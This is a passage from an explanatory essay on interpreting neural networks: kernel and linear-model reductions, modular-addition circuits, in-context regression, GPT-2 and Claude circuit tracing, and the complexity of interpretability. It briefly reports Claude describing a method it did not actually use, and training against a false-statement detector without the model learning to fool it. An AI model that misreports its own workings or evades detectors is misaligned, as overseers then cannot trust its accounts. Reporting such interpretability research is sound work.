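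Bell and colleagues fixed much of this. They proved that a network trained in finite steps equals a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. For classifiers with the standard loss function, they take the logarithms of the predicted probabilities as the output, which keeps each example's error signal constant and reduces the sum to a single kernel machine with proper weights. Their proof requires the network to start with the same output for every input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended Domingos's formula to training on random batches of data and to popular methods such as Adam. The extended formula describes the average output over the random batches, and its assumptions exclude ReLUs.

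Even the repaired theorem doesn't provide a simpler model. To compute the kernel, a researcher must first train the network and record its weights at every training step. The formula can help trace a prediction back to influential training examples, but it doesn't describe how the trained network computes an output from an input.

The theorem also doesn't show that networks fail to learn features. On the parity task with a hint, a network succeeds where every fixed kernel of moderate size fails, so the path kernel or its weights must encode which switches are connected. Domingos would call this selecting features from a space that the network's design already fixes, which is fair, but selecting features based on the data is what other researchers mean by feature learning.

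### Deep Bayesian networks as generalised linear models

Carpenter compared networks to generalised linear models because the two have a similar form. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved a much stronger connection, but for an idealised task. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs. A "student" is given the teacher's design but not its weights. It averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights, counting settings more heavily if they fit the labelled examples better. This Bayesian student has the lowest possible average squared error on this task. The number of examples and the widths of the layers grow in proportion to the number of values in each input, d.

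Under these conditions, the hidden layers can be removed one at a time. Each removal replaces the activation function φ with a straight line plus random noise:

φ(z) → ρz + √ε × noise

Here ρ is the average slope of φ when z follows a standard bell curve, and ε is the average of φ² minus ρ². Later layers need slightly different formulas because their inputs have a different spread. If φ is a sine wave, ρ is 0.61 and ε is 0.06, so the line accounts for 85% of the variation in a neuron's value and the noise for 15%. Removing all the hidden layers leaves only a generalised linear model.

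The noise replaces the curved part of φ. The teacher's weights determine that part exactly, but each layer has about d² weights, and a student with only about d examples cannot learn enough about them to predict the curved part. Treating it as noise therefore loses no accuracy. With more data, the student can learn the pattern, and Camilli and colleagues expect the reduction to fail when the number of examples reaches about d². For 1,000 inputs, that means roughly a million examples rather than a few thousand. Their proof covers any number of examples that grows more slowly than d^1.5.

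The other assumptions are also restrictive. The inputs are pure random noise, unlike photographs or text, and φ must be smooth and symmetric about zero, which rules out ReLUs. A linear teacher also generates a separate dataset for the linear model. The theorem therefore equates the lowest possible errors on two different tasks. As Camilli and colleagues point out, it doesn't give the error of a linear model fitted to the deep teacher's data, so it cannot establish even the equal-prediction claim for a given dataset. They call the result a "trivialisation" of deep networks and recommend studying networks with much more data.

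### Decision trees and linear pieces

Some exact rewrites need neither infinite width nor random data. Among inputs for which the same ReLUs output zero, every layer is linear, so the whole network is just a linear regression. For the staircase lamp, let s = x₁ + x₂. The network has three pieces:

- if s is below 0, the output is 0
- if s is between 0 and 1, the output is s
- if s is above 1, the output is 2 − s

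A decision tree that tests s at most twice gives the same output as the network for every input, including those with dimmers set to halfway.

In *Merging Two Cultures* (2021), Bhadra, Datta and colleagues use this kind of picture to relate networks to trees. An ordinary tree cuts the space of inputs into rectangles, while a hidden layer can cut it with sloping lines. In one of their examples, no single straight line can separate two groups of points. Four hidden neurons give four lines that divide the plane into nine regions. A logistic regression then predicts a point's group by adding up a contribution from each line, which depends on the side the point is on.

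Nine regions are easy to draw, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. As s goes from 0 to 2, the lamp's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Doubling this output and feeding it into a second copy of the lamp network as its s makes the final output rise and fall twice, so it has four linear pieces. Each further copy adds two neurons and doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces, and 50 copies have 100 neurons and about 10¹⁵ pieces. A tree that listed all 10¹⁵ pieces would be too long to read, even though the network is simply 50 copies of the lamp network, each taking double the previous copy's output as its input. Domingos similarly notes that deep networks can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than shallow ones.

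Large inputs cause the same problem even in a network with one hidden layer. With the 784 pixels of the digit exercise, 30 neurons can be on or off in more than a billion combinations, each with its own linear formula. A trained network may use far fewer of them on real images. For any one image, a researcher can calculate the formula that applies and see how much each pixel matters, but a small change to the image may make a different formula apply.

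The exact rewrite doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models. An attention head multiplies numbers from earlier tokens by weights that also depend on the input, so its output isn't made of linear pieces.

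## Networks found to carry out algorithms

Researchers have looked inside a few small networks and changed parts of them to test in detail whether they work by the same mechanism as simple statistical models. Some of the steps they found resemble textbook methods, including linear regression.

### Changing one value at a time

The staircase lamp network computes h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ counts the switches that are up and h₂ is 1 only when both are up. When one switch is up, raising the other changes the hidden values from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and the output from 1 to 0. Because both hidden values change, watching them doesn't reveal which one turned the lamp off.

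Activation patching, which replaces one internal value with its value from another input, can show that h₂ turns the lamp off when both switches are up. If the network runs with one switch up but h₂ is given the value it has when both are up, the output falls from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1 and the lamp goes off. If h₁ is given its value from the other input instead, the output rises to 2 and the lamp stays on.

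A third neuron that always equals h₂ but has an outgoing weight of zero would also show whether both switches are up, but patching it would not change the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require more than a correlation to say that internal activity represents a property of the input. The network must also use the information, and patching must be able to make it respond to one input as if it were another.

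A weakness of patching is that it can put a network in a state that no normal input produces. The patched lamp network, for example, gives outputs of −1 and 2, which never occur when the switches are simply up or down. In a large network, a component may have effects in such a state that it doesn't have in normal use.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-studied example is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after their sum is divided by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. The network has a single layer but more than 200,000 parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose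 to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

A clock face adds modulo 12. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three hours are 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of one o'clock. The transformer also places numbers on circles, but it uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle

θ(a) = 360° × k × a / 113

and the network represents it by cos θ(a) and sin θ(a). According to Nanda and colleagues, it then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

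cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)

sin(θ(a) + θ(b)) = sin θ(a) cos θ(b) + cos θ(a) sin θ(b)

With k = 14, the number 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. The first identity gives (−0.47)(−0.91) − (−0.88)(0.41) = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the position of 17.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)), which is 1 for the right answer. On a single circle, wrong answers can score almost as well, as 25 does when k = 14, because it is only 3.2° away from 17. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the candidates for 70 + 60 score as follows.

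| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for the five waves is strong. The network produces 113 scores for each pair, about 1.4 million numbers in total, and a sum of five cosines with five fitted weights accounts for 95% of their variation. The error rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, but fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

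The researchers fitted the five weights by ordinary least squares. In that sense, a network with more than 200,000 parameters reduces to a regression with five. But the inputs to that regression are cosines of a + b − c at five particular frequencies, and they only knew which frequencies to use because they had looked inside the network.

Examining the network's internals also explained the sudden improvement. The five waves began to replace memorised answers after about 1,400 passes and kept growing until about 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only as training removed the rest of the memorised solution.

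### Corrections to the account

The five-wave formula describes the outputs, but several methods could produce them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 in similar transformers. In one version, they fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally. They concluded that this version averages the two points on the circle, rather than multiplying cosines and sines like the method they call the Clock.

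Zhong and colleagues call one method of adding numbers on a clock face the Pizza, because it uses lines through the centre that cut the circle into slices. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre at 15° clockwise from 12. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, such as 12 and 1, lies on the same line. Doubling 15° gives 30°, or one o'clock, which is the sum.

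The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are different. The strength of the signal is the absolute value of the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers, which is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, a formula with this factor explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs and three circles for 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

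Zhong and colleagues had run every possible input to confirm that the feed-forward layer doubles the angle, but this didn't explain how it does so. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred angle and pushes the output towards twice that angle. The sum of many neurons' contributions approximates an integral whose exact value points to the doubled angle. Even eight neurons, with preferred angles 45° apart, turn 15° into about 27°, which is close enough to 30° to pick one o'clock. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove limits on the layer's error without running every input.

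Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then challenged the distinction between the two methods in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the published Clock network, the first layer of neurons worked with added points, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

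Much of the original account still holds. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle, in both the first layer's weights and the last layer's. But the account of the steps in between has changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The Clock came close to being behaviourally faithful but was not explanatorily faithful.

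In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these accounts describe one strategy at different levels of detail. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. In the table above, k = 14 barely separates 17 from 25, but k = 35 rules 25 out. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues found the strategy in networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

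### Regression carried out inside a prompt

In some experiments, the algorithm researchers looked for was regression itself. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the number 4. If the rule is a straight line through zero, the answer is 12. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes transformers trained from scratch on prompts like this, each with a new linear rule. The transformers predicted the answers about as well as least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. Their parameters stay fixed while they process a prompt, so they have to work out each new rule from the pairs.

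Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared a transformer trained on regression problems with several textbook methods, using problems with eight inputs. When the data contained no noise, its predictions agreed closely with least squares and much less closely with the other methods. The team also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out regression. They could decode the regression coefficients from the later layers of trained transformers, though they called this evidence preliminary.

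Attention is well suited to one way of fitting a regression, gradient descent. To find a slope w, start at zero and repeatedly apply

w → w + η × (sum of (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ over the pairs)

where η sets the step size. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which predicts 6 for the input 4. The second gives w = 2.25, which predicts 9, and further steps approach 12. After one step, the prediction for x is η times the sum of yᵢ × (xᵢx). This weights each recorded output by how well its input matches the new one, much as an attention head weights earlier tokens.

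Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the best possible weights for a single simplified attention layer carry out exactly one step of gradient descent, adjusted to the typical inputs. Their result for several layers is weaker, because it covers some of the weights at which training could stop, and training need not end at one of them.

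A harder test is to give the network numbers unlike those it was trained on. Least squares finds the slope 3 from (100, 300) and (200, 600) as easily as from the smaller pairs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports that a trained transformer handles new kinds of rule but not inputs from a different distribution. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports failures in settings where classical methods remain exact. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures as evidence that these networks memorise features of their training data instead of running least squares.

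The failures count against least squares, but they don't rule out gradient descent with a fixed step size. With η = 0.1, the first step on the larger pairs gives a slope of 15,000. There is still little direct evidence about the steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for gradient descent "still unclear", and describes trained transformers that mainly use a different method, computing the least-squares answer directly.

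A transformer that runs least squares perfectly is still not a linear regression on the numbers in its prompt. With one input variable, the slope is the sum of the xᵢyᵢ divided by the sum of the xᵢ², so the network has to multiply and divide those numbers, which no fixed weighted sum can do. These transformers were trained only on regression problems, so the experiments give little reason to think that a chatbot answers ordinary questions by fitting regressions.

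### Circuits in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model trained on ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The team patched in activity from sentences with other names and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that produces this answer. Some heads respond to the repetition of "John". Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the attention of a last group of heads away from "John". Those heads copy the remaining name to the output.

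To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, the team replaced the activity outside it with average values. The right name's lead over the wrong one was still 87% of its usual size. This is high coverage, but of a very narrow behaviour, since all the sentences followed a few templates. The circuit was also hard to identify, because when the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads largely took over.

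In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using a few active features at a time, each standing for a property such as "ends in 6". For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the method found by tracing.

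The same team found that the model plans rhymes. Before it started a line to rhyme with "grab it", its feature for "rabbit" was active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. An account based only on the last few words would leave this out, because the planned word influences the words that lead up to it.

This tracing is much less complete than the circuit found in GPT-2 small for a single task. It gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism. It also leaves out how attention heads select the tokens they draw on.

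### Whether people can understand what networks learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this line of research depends on an assumption they call Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to how a network behaves, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. They expect some structure because a network can only succeed on new inputs by exploiting regularities in the data, and regularities allow a shorter description. But they point out that a short description may not be understandable, and give a zip file as an example. They add that a network may rely on "alien concepts" that no person can grasp. They do not argue that the assumption is true, and leave that to future work.

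Guest and colleagues see less to discover, because they think what remains unknown is the data that the network stores in compressed form. The addition network is a good test of this view. The view fits the early stage of training, when the network had memorised its training pairs and failed on the others. Later, the network gave correct answers for almost 9,000 pairs it had never received, which it could not have done by storing memorised sums. The five waves could be called "compressed data", but then the method of compression is what needs explaining.

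Chapman's picture of many shallow patterns fits the evidence better. The two paths for 36 + 59 look more like a collection of small rules than the school method, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on bags of faulty heuristics. But small rules can combine into a procedure that works on new cases, as the circles do in modular addition. Anyone who reduces networks to stored data or shallow rules must now also explain AI proofs of open problems, such as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

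One recent result supports the optimists. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed much messier than those that add, with every frequency present at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the waves analysts used to describe the networks, which suit addition but not multiplication. Suitable waves reveal that the network converts multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The researchers could recognise this method because mathematicians had known discrete logarithms for centuries. A network that used an unfamiliar method would be harder to decipher, even if the method were just as short.

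## Why analysing a network is harder than building one

Training a network to add modulo 113 takes a short program and a table of sums, but working out how such networks add took several research teams from 2023 to 2025, and they revised each other's accounts. Analysis may lag behind construction because few people do it and it earns little, or because it is a harder problem. Evidence supports both explanations.

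### What each job requires

A builder needs training data, an architecture (the network's design), an optimiser such as gradient descent, and a way to score the result. To find out whether a wider layer helps, the builder trains the network with and without it and compares the errors on test data, without having to know why one version does better. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops tools for analysing networks, calls this an expensive process of "guess-and-check". It works because each trial produces a score, and the builder can keep the changes that improve it.

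The people who build a neural network know its design and how it was trained, but not what the training produced. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but finds the phrase misleading when there are millions or billions of connected statistics. Similarly, knowing that rivers are just water tells a person almost nothing about any given river.

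An analyst needs a hypothesis about what the network does and an experiment that can show whether a part of it causes an output. The analyst also needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise the answer, and some standard for judging explanations. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the work to biology. Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The team worked roughly like this:

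1. They grouped the neurons in the first five layers by the patterns that excite them, such as lines, colour contrasts and curves.
2. They traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input.
3. They considered a rival hypothesis, that these neurons respond only to certain curved objects, and tested it with artificial curves. The colour and fill of the curves made no difference.
4. They built a replacement by hand, choosing each weight to fit their account, and found that it responded much like the original.

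The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm. Early neurons detect edges, later ones join the edges into short lines and slight curves, and the last ones join those into full curves. Few analyses of networks are as thorough, and this one covers only one ability in the early layers of one classifier.

The team never had a score that could confirm "curve" as the right description or show that the account was complete. A builder who compares accuracies of 94% and 95% knows which network is better, but an analyst choosing between a one-sentence explanation that covers 80% of a network's behaviour and a ten-page one that covers 95% has no agreed way to weigh length against coverage. According to Goodfire's essay, most proposed benchmarks for analysis either measure something with no clear link to outcomes that matter or require abilities that seem far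 off.

### The car that followed the grass

Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes an early case from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while a computer recorded the camera's view and his steering, then let the network take over. The network steered well until the car approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

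Pomerleau found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

He could not have detected the problem from his training score, because following the grass and following the road produce the same steering on an ordinary road. To choose images that would separate the two rules, he needed some idea of what to vary, which could have been shadows, lane markings, the horizon or the railings of the bridge. With 20 candidate cues, he would have had to test each one, and also the 190 pairs in case the network relied on a combination.

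People already know what grass is, but a network might use features that nobody has thought of. In the same article, Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagines a network that predicts breast cancer from signs in mammograms that no doctor knows about. An analyst could not put such a sign on a list of candidates. Kästner and Crook are less worried, because biologists have often had to invent concepts for things they didn't yet understand. That is a fair reply, but it adds inventing concepts to the analyst's job.

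### Reading a turbulence network's filters

Knowledge of the subject enabled Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) to analyse their networks in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2023. Computer models of weather and climate use a coarse grid, so they miss small swirls in the flow and must estimate their effect. The team trained networks to do this for simulated two-dimensional turbulence. Each network has 11 layers, nine of which contain 4,096 filters each. Each filter is a 5 × 5 square of weights, so those nine layers contain 921,600 weights in total.

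The team wanted to adapt a trained network to a different flow by retraining one or two layers on a tenth of the usual data. The conventional advice, based on work with photographs, is to retrain the layers nearest the output. But in all three test cases, the second layer was the best single layer to retrain. In one case, retraining the tenth layer left the simulation as poor as it had been without retraining.

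To find out why, the researchers looked at the filters. They could not interpret the 25 raw weights, so they used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths. A simpler filter with three weights, (¼, ½, ¼), turns the constant row 1, 1, 1 into 1 and the alternating row −1, 1, −1 into 0. It passes slow changes and blocks fast ones, so engineers call it a low-pass filter. The filter (−¼, ½, −¼) is a high-pass filter, because it gives 0 for the constant row and 1 for the alternating one.

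The network's filters were combinations of low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters, the last of which pass only a middle range of frequencies. Retraining substantially changed only a few of them. It turned several nearly inactive filters in the second layer into low-pass ones, but produced hardly any new low-pass filters in the tenth. The new flows differed from the old in their large swirls, and capturing that difference requires new low-pass filters.

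The team used this to develop a way to choose in advance which layer to retrain. An engineer compares the sizes of the swirls in the two flows, then adjusts each layer's weights slightly to see how smoothly the error changes.

Physicists have studied turbulence by wavelength since Andrey Kolmogorov's work in the 1940s, so the team knew which method to try. An analyst who knew only about neural networks might have found the 25 numbers meaningless and stopped there. Knowledge of the subject also helped in the aftershock dispute, where the simple model that matched the deep network came from people who knew that aftershocks become less frequent with distance.

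Even so, the analysis explains only a few changed filters, not the whole network. Subel and colleagues say it is still hard to understand everything the original network learned, and that their findings may be specific to these flows and this design. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025) applied the approach to ocean turbulence and found similar filters. Some of them passed several separate ranges of wavelengths, and the study concludes that classifying filters is only a starting point for explaining how they process information.

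### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors. The simulation could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

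Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a chip, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, which might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

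The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as the circuits that add numbers, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose only Donkey Kong adds numbers large enough to need the adder's highest digit. Breaking a transistor that computes that digit would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running, even though the transistor only helps add numbers.

The other methods had similar trouble. Sorting transistors by their connections produced several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. The methods found real patterns but missed the organisation that engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction and carries it out.

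Jonas and Kording could record every wire and alter any transistor in the simulated chip, but this didn't help them much. Their experience weakens Kästner and Crook's reply to people who compare networks with brains, which is that researchers know a network's design, training data and every weight, and can run any experiment on it with complete precision.

Full access is more useful for narrower experiments. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have taught them more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists can rarely isolate one function in a living brain. People who analyse networks can isolate one, as they did when they tested GPT-2 small on sentences built from a few templates. But they still have to recognise what they find. Jonas and Kording could tell their results were misleading only because they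 already knew what an adder was.

### Who does the work

Gyges has the impression that Anthropic does more of this analysis than any other company and that most AI companies do not treat it as a high priority. The website of If Anyone Builds It similarly claims that AI experts spend their time adjusting the code that trains networks, and that almost nobody looks at the resulting numbers. It adds that when these experts hear "nobody understands what goes on inside an AI", they may feel indignant because they take it as a claim about the training process, which they know well. These are impressions, not counts of researchers or money, so they support the view that analysis is understaffed but do not show by how much.

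Incentives favour building networks over analysing them. A trick that makes networks work better is worth a lot of money, as Gyges notes, while a better explanation of an existing network may earn nothing. In science, a baseline is one of the easiest kinds of analysis, but a strong one can only make a new network look less impressive, which may be why so many of the earthquake studies had none.

Some scientists also see little need for explanations. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Scientific American, points out that people trust their own brains without knowing how they work. That argument is reasonable for a tool that people can check in other ways, but less comforting for a self-driving car that works on every road until it fails at a bridge.

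Analysis can also cost far more than training. If an image classifier costs $50 to train and analysing it takes ten person-years at $250,000 a year, the analysis costs 50,000 times as much as the training. Kästner and Crook accept that the expense may be justified only when the stakes are high. They expect the cost to fall, because what researchers learn about one language model may apply to others. They also see an advantage in slow analysis, because governments would have more time to react if companies had to explain a system before using it for important decisions.

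### Kroll's argument that opacity is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) holds the people who build and run these systems responsible for them. They chose each system's purpose and data and decided that it worked well enough to use, so they can be asked for their reasons even if no one can follow the calculations. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aircraft are also complex and their makers still guarantee how they will behave.

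Kroll describes a lending model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants. Good clothes may indicate a good income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily exploit the rule. A careful lender would find and reject such a rule during review. When an organisation applies a learning method to data without asking what it should capture, Kroll calls the resulting opacity a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice".

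Kroll accepts that learned mechanisms are generally hard to understand and that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can find out about a program. But Kroll argues that designers can work around those limits, and that careful testing usually matters more than knowing the exact mechanism.

For Pomerleau's car, design records would have included the goal of steering like a human driver but nothing about grass. Testing the car on roads without grass would have exposed the problem safely. For a bank or a court, Kroll's position fits well with Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start.

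Testing covers much less of what a general-purpose system can do. Kästner and Crook argue that there are often too many possible inputs to test them all. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

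### Using analysis during training

Analysis would attract more people if it made networks better. Goodfire's essay proposes using it to steer training, which the company calls "intentional design". Suppose developers train a model on maths answers that happen to be written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split each training update into parts with labels such as "pirate speech", so a person could keep the maths and discard the rest.

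Just deleting the part of the network that produces pirate speech doesn't work. The training examples still reward pirate speech, so the network learns another way to produce it. According to the essay, better methods exist, though the current ones mostly handle fairly simple behaviours.

This approach would give analysts a score much like the one builders have. They could measure how often their tools make training produce the intended result, and use that measurement to improve the tools. The turbulence study is already a modest example, since its analysis identified the right layer to retrain.

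Goodfire reports training a language model against a detector of false statements without the model learning to fool the detector, a common worry about such training. The detector used the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter, and it still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so its optimism deserves some caution. A tool can also change a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the mechanism, so success at controlling behaviour would not settle whether an explanation is right.

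### Explaining a single decision

More staff and better incentives would not help much if the questions themselves take too long to answer. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for the large class of problems called NP-complete, and most experts believe none exists.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses computational complexity to examine the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. The paper considers models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and analyses how hard it is to answer certain questions about one decision.

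For example, a rejected borrower may want to know the smallest number of changes that would get the loan approved. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a linear model and approves anyone with at least 5 points:

score = 4 × (has a job) + 3 × (has savings) + 2 × (owns a home) − 3 × (missed a payment)

An applicant with a job and a missed payment, but no savings or home, scores 1. Savings would add 3 points, a clean payment record 3 and a home 2. No single change is enough, but savings and a clean payment record together bring the score to 7. With a linear model, choosing the largest changes first always finds the fewest needed.

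Sorting inputs by their individual effects fails for a network because the effect of changing one input can depend on the others. When two switches control a staircase lamp, for example, raising one turns the light on or off depending on the position of the other. A search might have to try combinations of inputs, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of 100.

The table gives the results, with the technical name of each difficulty class in brackets.

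| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Hard (#P-complete) | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) |

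The question in every row is hard to answer for networks because they can imitate any logical circuit. The lamp's second neuron, h₂, computes "and", while the neuron max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". These two are enough to build every logical circuit, so a fast method that answered these questions for all networks would also answer them for all logical circuits.

The results mostly support the common belief. Linear models and trees each do better on a different question. The exact count in the last row is hard for linear models, but a fast method can approximate it, and no such method is likely to exist for networks. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under further assumptions, that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

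All this concerns how much work a computer must do to find an explanation, not whether a person can understand it, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. For a linear model as large as the hospital regression, the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision might contain thousands.

### Finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the inside of a network. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit for an input if it still gives the full network's output when all the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a network has such a circuit below a given size is NP-complete. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work for every possible input.

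Circuits are hard to find partly because there are so many candidates. The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. The researchers who found it relied on hypotheses and experiments instead of testing every combination.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is still hard in shallower networks, and that finding one close to the smallest is hard too. Several related problems are also hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose patching produces a given output.

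Some more modest tasks can be done quickly, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, or finding a circuit that reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. Suppose removing all 1,000 neurons in a network changes its output. An analyst can put the neurons in any order, remove the first 500 and check the output. If it has changed, the next test removes only the first 250, and if not, the first 750. About ten such tests identify a neuron whose removal changes the output once the ones before it are gone.

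The remaining circuit can still include hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which remove one component at a time, are suited to finding these looser circuits. This would explain why the circuits these methods find often look convincing on the inputs tested but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

### What worst-case results imply

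Under standard assumptions, these proofs rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse, and people have found a short explanation of the curve detectors.

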